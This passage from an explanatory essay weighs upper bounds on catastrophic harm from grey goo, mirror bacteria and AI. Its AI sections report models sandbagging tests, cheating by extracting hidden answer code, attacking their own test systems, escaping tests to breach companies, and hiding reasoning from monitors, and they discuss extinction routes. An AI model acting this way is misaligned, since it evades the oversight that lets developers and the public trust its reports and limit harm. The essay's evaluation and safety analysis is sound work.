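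The two results are compatible. Researchers can estimate how often epidemics of a familiar size occur even when they can't pin down the average or maximum size. Both groups would have to assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data to say anything about an epidemic that kills several billion people. Cirillo and Taleb's method caps deaths at the number of people alive, so the cap doesn't help estimate the maximum.

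## Self-replicating nanomachines and mirror bacteria

Immune systems could at least partly recognise the germs that caused past epidemics, and bacteria that live outside a host face threats such as viruses and the amoebae that eat them. Scientists have worried that self-replicating machines smaller than bacteria, and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, might escape these checks, though nobody has made either.

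### Drexler's replicator

In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined an "assembler", a device with a tiny arm that places atoms by following an instruction tape. A version that could copy itself would need several arms, a tape reader, machinery to process chemicals and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that it would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. He assumed it could place a million atoms a second, about as fast as the fastest enzymes process molecules. At that rate, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes in good conditions.

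Each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion, after ten hours. If only the first machine made copies, there would be just 36 copies by then. Drexler calculated that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

The doubling is easy to calculate, but it is hard to predict when the replicators would run out of raw material. In a later chapter, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could use the living world as their raw material and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

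### Materials, energy and heat

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* ("ecophagy" means eating the environment), tried to work out what would slow the machines down. He estimated that the smallest machine able to digest all kinds of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. If such machines started evenly spread over the Earth and nothing slowed them, they could convert all living matter in about two hours.

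He first considered the materials the machines would need. They would consist largely of carbon, which makes up about 23% of the weight of living things, so they could never weigh more than about 23% of the living matter they consumed. Some published designs contained about 40 times the proportion of sulphur found in living things. Collecting enough sulphur could slow those machines by the same factor, though other designs might need less.

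Self-replicating nanomachines could get enough energy to destroy life on the surface, but not to consume the rock deep below it. Living matter on land stores about ten times as much energy per square metre as sunlight delivers in an eight-hour day, and burning all of it would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. Natural radioactivity in deep rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while designs for such machines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre.

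Distance would give little protection against self-replicating nanomachines. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would take about 30 days to cover the Earth from one place, but only 40 minutes if somebody released them in a million places.

The strongest limit Freitas found was waste heat. Building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules (MJ), and if too many machines worked at once, they would burn the living things they were trying to eat. The shortest time *t* for the last doubling of the population is

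*t* = *E*/(*P*ₜ − *P*ₛ),

where *E* is the heat released, *P*ₛ is the power the Earth receives from the Sun and *P*ₜ is the power it radiates at a given temperature, which rises as the fourth power of the absolute temperature. Freitas ignored the greenhouse effect, so his Earth starts at 8 °C. He calculated these times:

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
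|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C warmer) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

He concluded from the first row that machines that warmed the world by only 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish. This looks too long on his own figures. The estimate assumes 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter, or about 5 × 10²³ joules in total, but less than a quarter of that matter could become machines. He also puts the energy released by burning all living matter at only about 10²³ joules. At 4 °C of warming, the Earth would shed about 10¹⁶ extra watts, enough to remove the heat from building the machines in four to five months.

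The right-hand column of the table is a bigger problem for the argument. Drexler had suggested that machines might in theory waste only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, which would make everything 1,000 times faster. Freitas replied that nobody had a design nearly that efficient, and that plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they capture. That is a good reason to expect slower machines, at least at first. But an upper bound on speed should assume the most efficient machine that physics allows, rather than the fairly ordinary one Freitas assumed.

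### Fast and hot, or slow and hidden

Anyone who wanted to use such machines as a weapon would have to trade speed against secrecy, because a population that doubled as fast as it could would produce enough heat to be detected early. In one of Freitas's examples, once the machines weighed just 0.001% of all living matter, they would have to slow down to keep the Earth below 27 °C. The remaining 17 or so doublings would then take about seven months.

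Slower machines would be harder to notice, but they would give people more time. Below a certain speed, they might not make progress, because plants would grow back. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove 0.4% to 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth. At those rates, they would need 10 to 250 years to consume an amount equal to everything now alive.

He concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to allow early detection. His "gray dust" case fits that conclusion badly. These machines would float in the air, build themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. Ignoring the time needed to spread around the world, he calculated that the descendants of a single machine could block out the Sun in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect a 1% dimming only about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. He thought better dust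 monitors might detect a population a million times smaller, which at the same growth rate would give about 14 hours' warning. His proposed defence, a fleet of machines dragging fine nets through the air, would take 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, though he suggested bigger nets could do it in 15 minutes.

The dust would at least replicate more slowly once it blocked the sunlight, because the machines would shade one another. It may also be impossible to build. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) doubted that anyone could make a replicator entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, since most sizable designs also needed heavier atoms.

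Freitas's limits apply to how fast the machines could spread and how soon people could notice, but not to how much the machines would destroy if nobody stopped them. The 23% figure is a ceiling only on the weight of the machines. Living things that lost all their carbon would be dead, and the other 77% would be sludge.

Detecting the machines would help only if people could then destroy them, and Freitas's proposed defences were also nanomachines that did not exist. In one plan, about 10²¹ of them would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Bill Joy, who had compared self-replicating robots with bombs earlier that year, objected to the idea of such a shield. Freitas also called for an immediate international moratorium on building free-living artificial replicators, and for satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots.

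### Why the fear of grey goo faded

In 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the British government. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no serious interest in developing them. They were more concerned that people might breathe in the tiny loose particles that factories were already producing. They wanted regulators to treat these particles as new chemicals.

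In the same year, Chris Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that nobody would need a free-living replicator. They proposed fixing tiny machines in place inside a factory, like robot arms in a car plant, and supplying them with instructions, power and specially prepared chemicals. The factory could build parts for another factory, so production could still grow quickly. But a single machine would be useless outside the factory, because it could not move around, gather raw materials or evolve. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that such systems would be simpler and more efficient than self-replicating ones, and complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues.

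Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody might one day build a dangerous replicator on purpose, though it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to do it. They wanted a ban on such machines but thought ordinary weapons made by nanotechnology were a more pressing danger.

Neither publication put a limit on what a free-living replicator could do. The fear faded because nobody knew how to build one and the person who made the idea famous no longer thought anyone would want to. These are good reasons to consider the risk low for now, but either could change.

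### Molecules that come in two forms

Many molecules, like hands, cannot be rotated to match their mirror image. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life uses only one version of its main building blocks: left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed nucleotides in DNA and RNA.

A mirror bacterium would have every one of these molecules reversed. On its own, with suitable food, it would work as well as its ordinary counterpart. But it would interact differently with other living things, because much of biology depends on molecules fitting together. For example, an enzyme that cuts up ordinary proteins cannot bind properly to mirror-image ones.

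Mirror bacteria could not arise naturally, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. The argument from natural analogues that reassured physicists about colliders therefore doesn't apply to them. Natural bacteria have multiplied for billions of years without destroying all other life, but that isn't evidence that mirror bacteria would be safe.

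### From one organism to global harm

Some researchers had hoped to create mirror bacteria, partly out of curiosity and partly to manufacture medicines. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that nobody should create them. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several people who had been working towards mirror life. Most of the 38 had initially doubted that it could be a major danger.

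The first step in their argument is that the bacteria escape the laboratory and find enough to eat. The second is that few things kill them. The viruses that infect bacteria need their host's machinery to reproduce, and a mirror bacterium's machinery could not read an ordinary virus's genes. Amoebae and other predators might fail to recognise or digest mirror bacteria, and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work.

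The third step is infection. Germs usually need special adaptations to invade a particular host, largely to get past its defences. But ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small injuries and leaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Immune systems detect many invaders by the shape of their molecules. Some immune cells also cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces to other immune cells, which helps the body make antibodies. Experiments show that mirror-image proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies. If the immune system failed to respond, even a bacterium with no special adaptations might multiply until it killed its host.

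Many other animals, as well as plants, might have the same weakness, although scientists know less about their immune systems. Infected animals could then carry the bacteria to new places, where the bacteria would keep multiplying, evolving and infecting new hosts. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

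This means that they know of no upper bound on the damage. They did not estimate how likely such a disaster is, and they called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". The accompanying technical report, about 300 pages long, considers whether anyone could make mirror bacteria and what the bacteria might do. According to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024), the technical report describes the risks as "potentially serious and wide-ranging".

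### Possible limits on mirror bacteria

The most obvious limit on the growth of mirror bacteria is food. They would struggle to use many of the sugars and amino acids that other organisms leave behind, since most have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and some common bacteria can live on these alone. Adamala and colleagues concluded that many natural environments, including the bodies of possible hosts, contain enough of these nutrients for mirror bacteria to grow.

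Mirror bacteria could still multiply enormously even if scarce food made them grow slowly, because a population's growth also depends on how fast its members die. Suppose an ordinary bacterium divides once a day, and predators and viruses kill half of the population each day. Its numbers stay the same. A mirror bacterium that divided only once every ten days, with nothing killing it, would grow 68-billion-fold in a year. Drexler's machine would complete the same 36 doublings in ten hours. Slow growth would delay the harm without limiting it, as long as births exceeded deaths. Food would eventually run short, but by then the bacteria could be living in soils and waters around the world.

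Scientists could try to make mirror bacteria safe by designing them to depend on a substance found only in laboratories. Biologists took a similar approach after the Asilomar conference in 1975, when they adopted weakened strains of *E. coli*. Adamala and colleagues objected that evolution or human error could defeat such a safeguard, and that using several at once would make escape less likely but not impossible. Their larger objection was that somebody could remove the safeguards on purpose. Once one laboratory had shown that mirror bacteria were possible, others could also make them without safeguards.

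Treatments might protect some people and crops. The handedness of most antibiotics affects whether they work, so chemists could make mirror-image versions to kill mirror bacteria. But nobody could treat every forest, field and wild animal, and the bacteria would keep evolving in the places people could not reach.

### Reasons for doubt

No one has observed a mirror bacterium, so all of this rests on what scientists know about mirror-image molecules and ordinary bacteria. Some evidence suggests that immune systems would have at least a partial defence. Animals produce short proteins that kill bacteria by punching holes in their outer membranes. In 1990, the chemist David Wade and his colleagues made mirror-image copies of several of these proteins and found that they killed ordinary bacteria as well as the originals did. By symmetry, the natural proteins should be able to kill mirror bacteria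 with similar membranes. This defence may not be enough on its own, since people born with faults in other parts of the immune system can die of ordinary infections despite having it.

A sceptic could doubt each step of the argument and still have reason to worry. Suppose the sceptic gave mirror bacteria only a one in four chance of growing well outdoors, and the same chance each of escaping most predators, causing lethal infections and doing so in many species. If these chances were independent, the probability of all four would be 1 in 256, which is far too high a risk to take with most of the world's animals and plants. The chances are probably not independent, because the last three steps all depend on the same reversed molecules. If reversal gave strong protection from predators, it would be more likely to protect the bacteria from immune systems too, so the combined probability would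 probably be higher than 1 in 256.

Other critics worry more about the response to the risk than about the biology. In *Nature* in 2025, Ting Zhu, a biochemist whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, argued that mirror cells were still a distant prospect and that fear of them should not hold back work on the molecules. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could make long-lasting drugs. Adamala and colleagues agree that most of this work should continue, because a molecule can't spread unless it can copy itself. But they also want to prevent anyone from producing certain essential components of a mirror cell, a limit that some other scientists disagree with.

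Two members of the group acknowledged in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that it was unclear what the rules would be or how anyone would enforce them. They thought mirror bacteria could become possible within 10 to 30 years.

### The halt

In February 2025, scientists, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar to discuss mirror life, 50 years after the conference there on recombinant DNA. Nearly 100 people signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to create it, whereas the 1975 conference let most experiments continue.

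According to Think Global Health, all known research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped by mid-2025. The organisers planned further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies began an independent study. The US funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms, but it would not by itself stop a private company or a laboratory in another country.

### Why scientists reacted differently

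Nobody has shown that grey goo or mirror bacteria would stop before destroying most of the life they could reach. People could also get the expected benefits of both technologies in other ways. Factories with fixed machinery could replace free-living replicators, and chemists can make mirror-image molecules without mirror bacteria.

But mirror bacteria are much more plausible. Engineers would have to invent every part of a nanomachine that could consume a forest, whereas ordinary bacteria already feed, divide and evolve, and their mirror images would work the same way. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* links the concern to recent advances in synthetic biology that had brought the necessary technology closer. The warning also came from people who might have built mirror bacteria themselves and had little to gain from exaggerating the danger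 of their work.

Freitas was reassured mainly by his expectation that the fastest nanomachines would be detectable by their heat. That reassurance doesn't apply to mirror bacteria either, because bacteria growing at ordinary speeds would produce about as much heat as the microbes around them. A satellite would probably detect nothing until plants began to die.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) made a respectable argument against trying to block nanotechnology. They thought such attempts would fail, and would mainly slow down responsible groups working on defences. This objection to halting research is weaker for mirror bacteria because, as Adamala and colleagues point out, scientists can study how immune systems respond to mirror-image molecules, and develop ways to detect mirror bacteria, without making the bacteria.

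## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

AI developers can test a model before they release it, whereas scientists can only reason about what a mirror bacterium would do, because nobody has made one. Several companies have promised to test whether their models can do certain dangerous things, such as break into well-protected computers or help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards to any that can. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run similar tests.

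Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do, which is at least one step before harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a dangerous ability as a hazard, as safety engineers use the term. A model that could help make a biological weapon is the hazard, the release of the weapon is the event, and the deaths are the consequence. If testers could prove that a model lacked this ability, they would have established a limit on the harm it could add by that route, whatever its users wanted. If the model has the ability, testers can't predict from the test how many people would die, because that depends on who uses the model and how others respond.

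Developers could also borrow methods from older industries, such as the fault trees that nuclear engineers use. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and recommended several. Koessler and Schuett thought fault trees might be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve economic and political events as well as failing parts. They also thought none of these methods would be enough without tests for dangerous capabilities.

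### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines two levels in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development. The levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

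OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it meets five criteria, including that somebody can measure it. Other dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests, go on a separate research list. The measurement requirement is reasonable, because a threshold that nobody can test for would be of little use, but it makes the main list depend partly on what testers know how to measure.

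METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three required tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, and they set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

A threshold depends on somebody's judgement, as did the "maximum credible accident" that reactor regulators once used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set a threshold at a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and concluded that Anthropic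 already seemed to have crossed its threshold. Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't easily check those conclusions.

### What a failed test can mean

Breaking into a well-protected computer in a fair test proves that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may have worded the task badly, stopped after too few attempts or left out a tool that a determined user would have. The model may also have detected the test and performed below its ability.

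The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzles that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with different software. The higher score is the relevant one for a safety test, because a malicious user would pick whichever software worked best. Sceptics reasonably object that it makes the model look too strong in comparisons with its rivals.

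Test results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a certain attack in 1% of tries, testers who try ten times have a 90% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

It is harder to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing so. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in the results. Both kinds of evidence depend on trust, because the reasoning might not show everything that affects the model's behaviour and METR could not check every answer itself.

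Success can mislead as well, if the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A model that cheats in this way may not be able to do the task itself, but its ability to get around its testers may be more worrying than the skill being tested.

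### Zero incidents in *n* trials

Even a perfectly designed test leaves some statistical doubt. Let *p* be the chance that a model does something dangerous in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing nothing dangerous in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the same rule that applied to reactor-years without an accident.

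| Trials, all without incident | 95% upper bound on the rate | Incidents this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes "honeypot" tests in which OpenAI gave a model the chance to attack the systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. Without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

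The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, but even ten would be enough to show that Astra behaved better than Sol. A model with Sol's rate of attempts would make none in ten tests only about once in 3,700 times. However, the upper bound on Astra's rate after ten tests would still be 26%, so the result is much better evidence of an improvement than of safety.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If testers ran ten tasks 100 times each, and the model's behaviour depended almost entirely on the task, they would learn about as much as from ten trials, and the bound would be close to 26% rather than 0.3%.

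More importantly, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is in a simulation, a million trials without a failure would show only how it behaves in simulations.

### Trials with people

Some dangers depend on what a person can do with a model's help. A model may answer exam questions about viruses correctly and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they asked 153 novices to attempt tasks related to producing a virus. They chose at random who could use AI models and who had to rely on the internet.

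Only four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. But none of these differences was statistically significant.

Because so few people finished, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. A rough calculation gives a 95% range from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and a six-point gain would nearly double the success rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

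The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent virologists over a summer. It can't show how much the models would help a trained biologist, or what later models could do. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began, developers had released stronger models.

### Models that outgrow their tests

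METR's best-known measure of ability is the "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates how long the tasks that a model fails half the time take people. This works only if the set includes tasks that are too hard for the model. In May 2026, METR said that its tasks could no longer measure the strongest models reliably, and the cheating it found in June made the measurements even harder to interpret.

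In November, METR published results from a new set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of their report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, so if METR wrote a task ten times too long for today's best model, the best model a year later would probably complete it about half the time.

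The models did worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this kind of test exaggerates what models can do, because testers favour tasks a computer can mark, which are tidier than real work. He points to OpenAI's data on its internal research. The length of task that models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in projections based on METR's chart.

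Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon take over whole research projects. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because checking whether a break-in worked is usually easy. A model's test scores may therefore be a better guide to its real-world performance in hacking than in scientific research.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Without waiting for tests to settle the question, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitored the rest. This caution seems right, because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability being tested.

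On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Astra had a perfect score on one test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

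OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Reaching the threshold did not stop the release, but it meant OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was incapable of a serious attack and had to argue instead that its safeguards would prevent one.

Those safeguards are also hard to test. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as software that screens requests. The chance of getting past all of them is probably much lower, but *Path to Astra* gives no figure.

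OpenAI has also updated some of its alignment evaluations since the release. These tests measure whether a model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI (2026) noted the change on 22 September in Astra's system card, the document that reports a model's test results, and added Astra's results on the new versions.

### The Hugging Face incident

To find out the most a model can do, testers need to switch off its safeguards, give it good tools and set it hard tasks. This makes the test itself more dangerous, a problem the biologists at Asilomar also faced.

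In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents (models that can take actions on a computer) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says that this happened while a model was trying to complete its task. As in the Castle Bravo test, the worst effects fell on people who had no part in the test.

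OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. That is somewhat reassuring for people who use those products but less relevant to testing, because tests that draw out a model's full abilities usually run without such safeguards.

Besides the attack on Hugging Face, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that Anthropic's Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

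After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its security. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out to find weaknesses. Isolation makes accidents less likely, but it also makes a test less like ordinary use, so good behaviour in a sealed environment is weaker evidence of how a model would behave outside it.

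### Safety cases

No single test can establish that a model is safe, so some researchers want developers to combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, including systems they use only inside the company.

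On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers prepare structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

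The documents would cover three kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring what it does. Developers would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level of this awareness that would block further training. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the review would work. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case would look for flaws in it and write a dissent, and the team would have to respond. Several senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

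The written dissent is a good idea because it gives somebody the job of finding errors in the argument, and, as with the collider reviews, a hidden error could matter far more than the stated risk. But everyone who can stop a run works for the company that wants to finish it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model by employees or customers.

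### Outside assessors

Outside testers have usually had little time and limited independence. METR (2026) had ten business days to run five tasks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. METR looked only at AI research and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

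In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

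Apollo Research will spend four months assessing four claims about OpenAI's models, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

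Of these four claims supporting a safety case, the second and third depend partly on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, testers might miss subversion, so that one failure would weaken three of the claims.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

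### Proposals for shared limits

On 1 December 2026, InfoCom reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company whose model was about to pass a limit would first have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control of a system whose abilities far exceeded their understanding, even if it shared their aims. They left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments should play.

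OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Developers already calculate it, and it can still show improvement after a model solves every puzzle in a set. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still become better at finding security flaws.

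## Whether harm from AI has a ceiling

The shared limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would apply to what an AI system can do, not to how much harm it could cause if it passed them. Unlike a bomb or a reactor, an AI system has no store of energy or poison that physically limits the harm. Most of the damage would come from things outside the system, such as viruses, weapons, power grids and the people it persuades, so nobody can work out the maximum harm by examining the system alone.

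### Means that nobody has listed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone, and that nobody can predict how. Yudkowsky has often compared the problem to playing chess against a strong program. A beginner can't predict the program's moves but can be confident of losing. The book includes a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developers, but only as an illustration.

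If an AI could find routes to harm that people haven't thought of, no list of checked routes sets an upper bound on the damage. An analyst might prove that an AI can't cause extinction with nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or anything else on the list, but the proof wouldn't cover a route missing from it. The history of nuclear weapons gives this argument some support. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb misjudged how lithium-7 would react, and the physicists who showed that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the air overlooked the carbon-14 it would produce. Those experts missed natural processes, whereas an AI might deliberately look for routes that analysts had missed.

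Chess leaves a lot of room for skill, but some contests don't. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can always draw against a perfect player. Skill also can't make up for every disadvantage, since even the best chess program can't win with a lone king against a king and queen. An AI would start with few physical resources and would have to get most of what it needed through people. The limit on the harm it could do therefore depends a lot on how much skill helps in taking control of the world, which nobody knows how to measure.

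Even if no list of what an AI system might try can be complete, that means only that the harm is open-ended, not that it is likely. To conclude that everyone would die, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that developers will build a system more capable than people, that its aims will conflict with human survival and that nobody will stop it. Their argument is weaker for systems no more capable than people. Experts can think of most of what such a system might try, so their list is useful.

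### RAND's three routes to extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) took the opposite approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. They asked what an AI would have to do to kill every human by each of three routes: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate warming of the climate. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

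Whatever method an AI used to try to kill everyone, the main obstacle would be that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 alive, and the AI would then have to find them or prevent them from recovering. A nuclear war might kill billions through famine, but Vermeer and his colleagues thought even a nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone.

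An AI could try to overheat the planet by getting factories to make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, but it would have to expand production enormously without anyone stopping it. Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas for electrical equipment, traps about 24,000 times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide, but the world makes only around 10,000 tonnes of it a year. If all of that leaked, it would have the effect of about 240 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than 1% of what people emit each year by burning fossil fuels.

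The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

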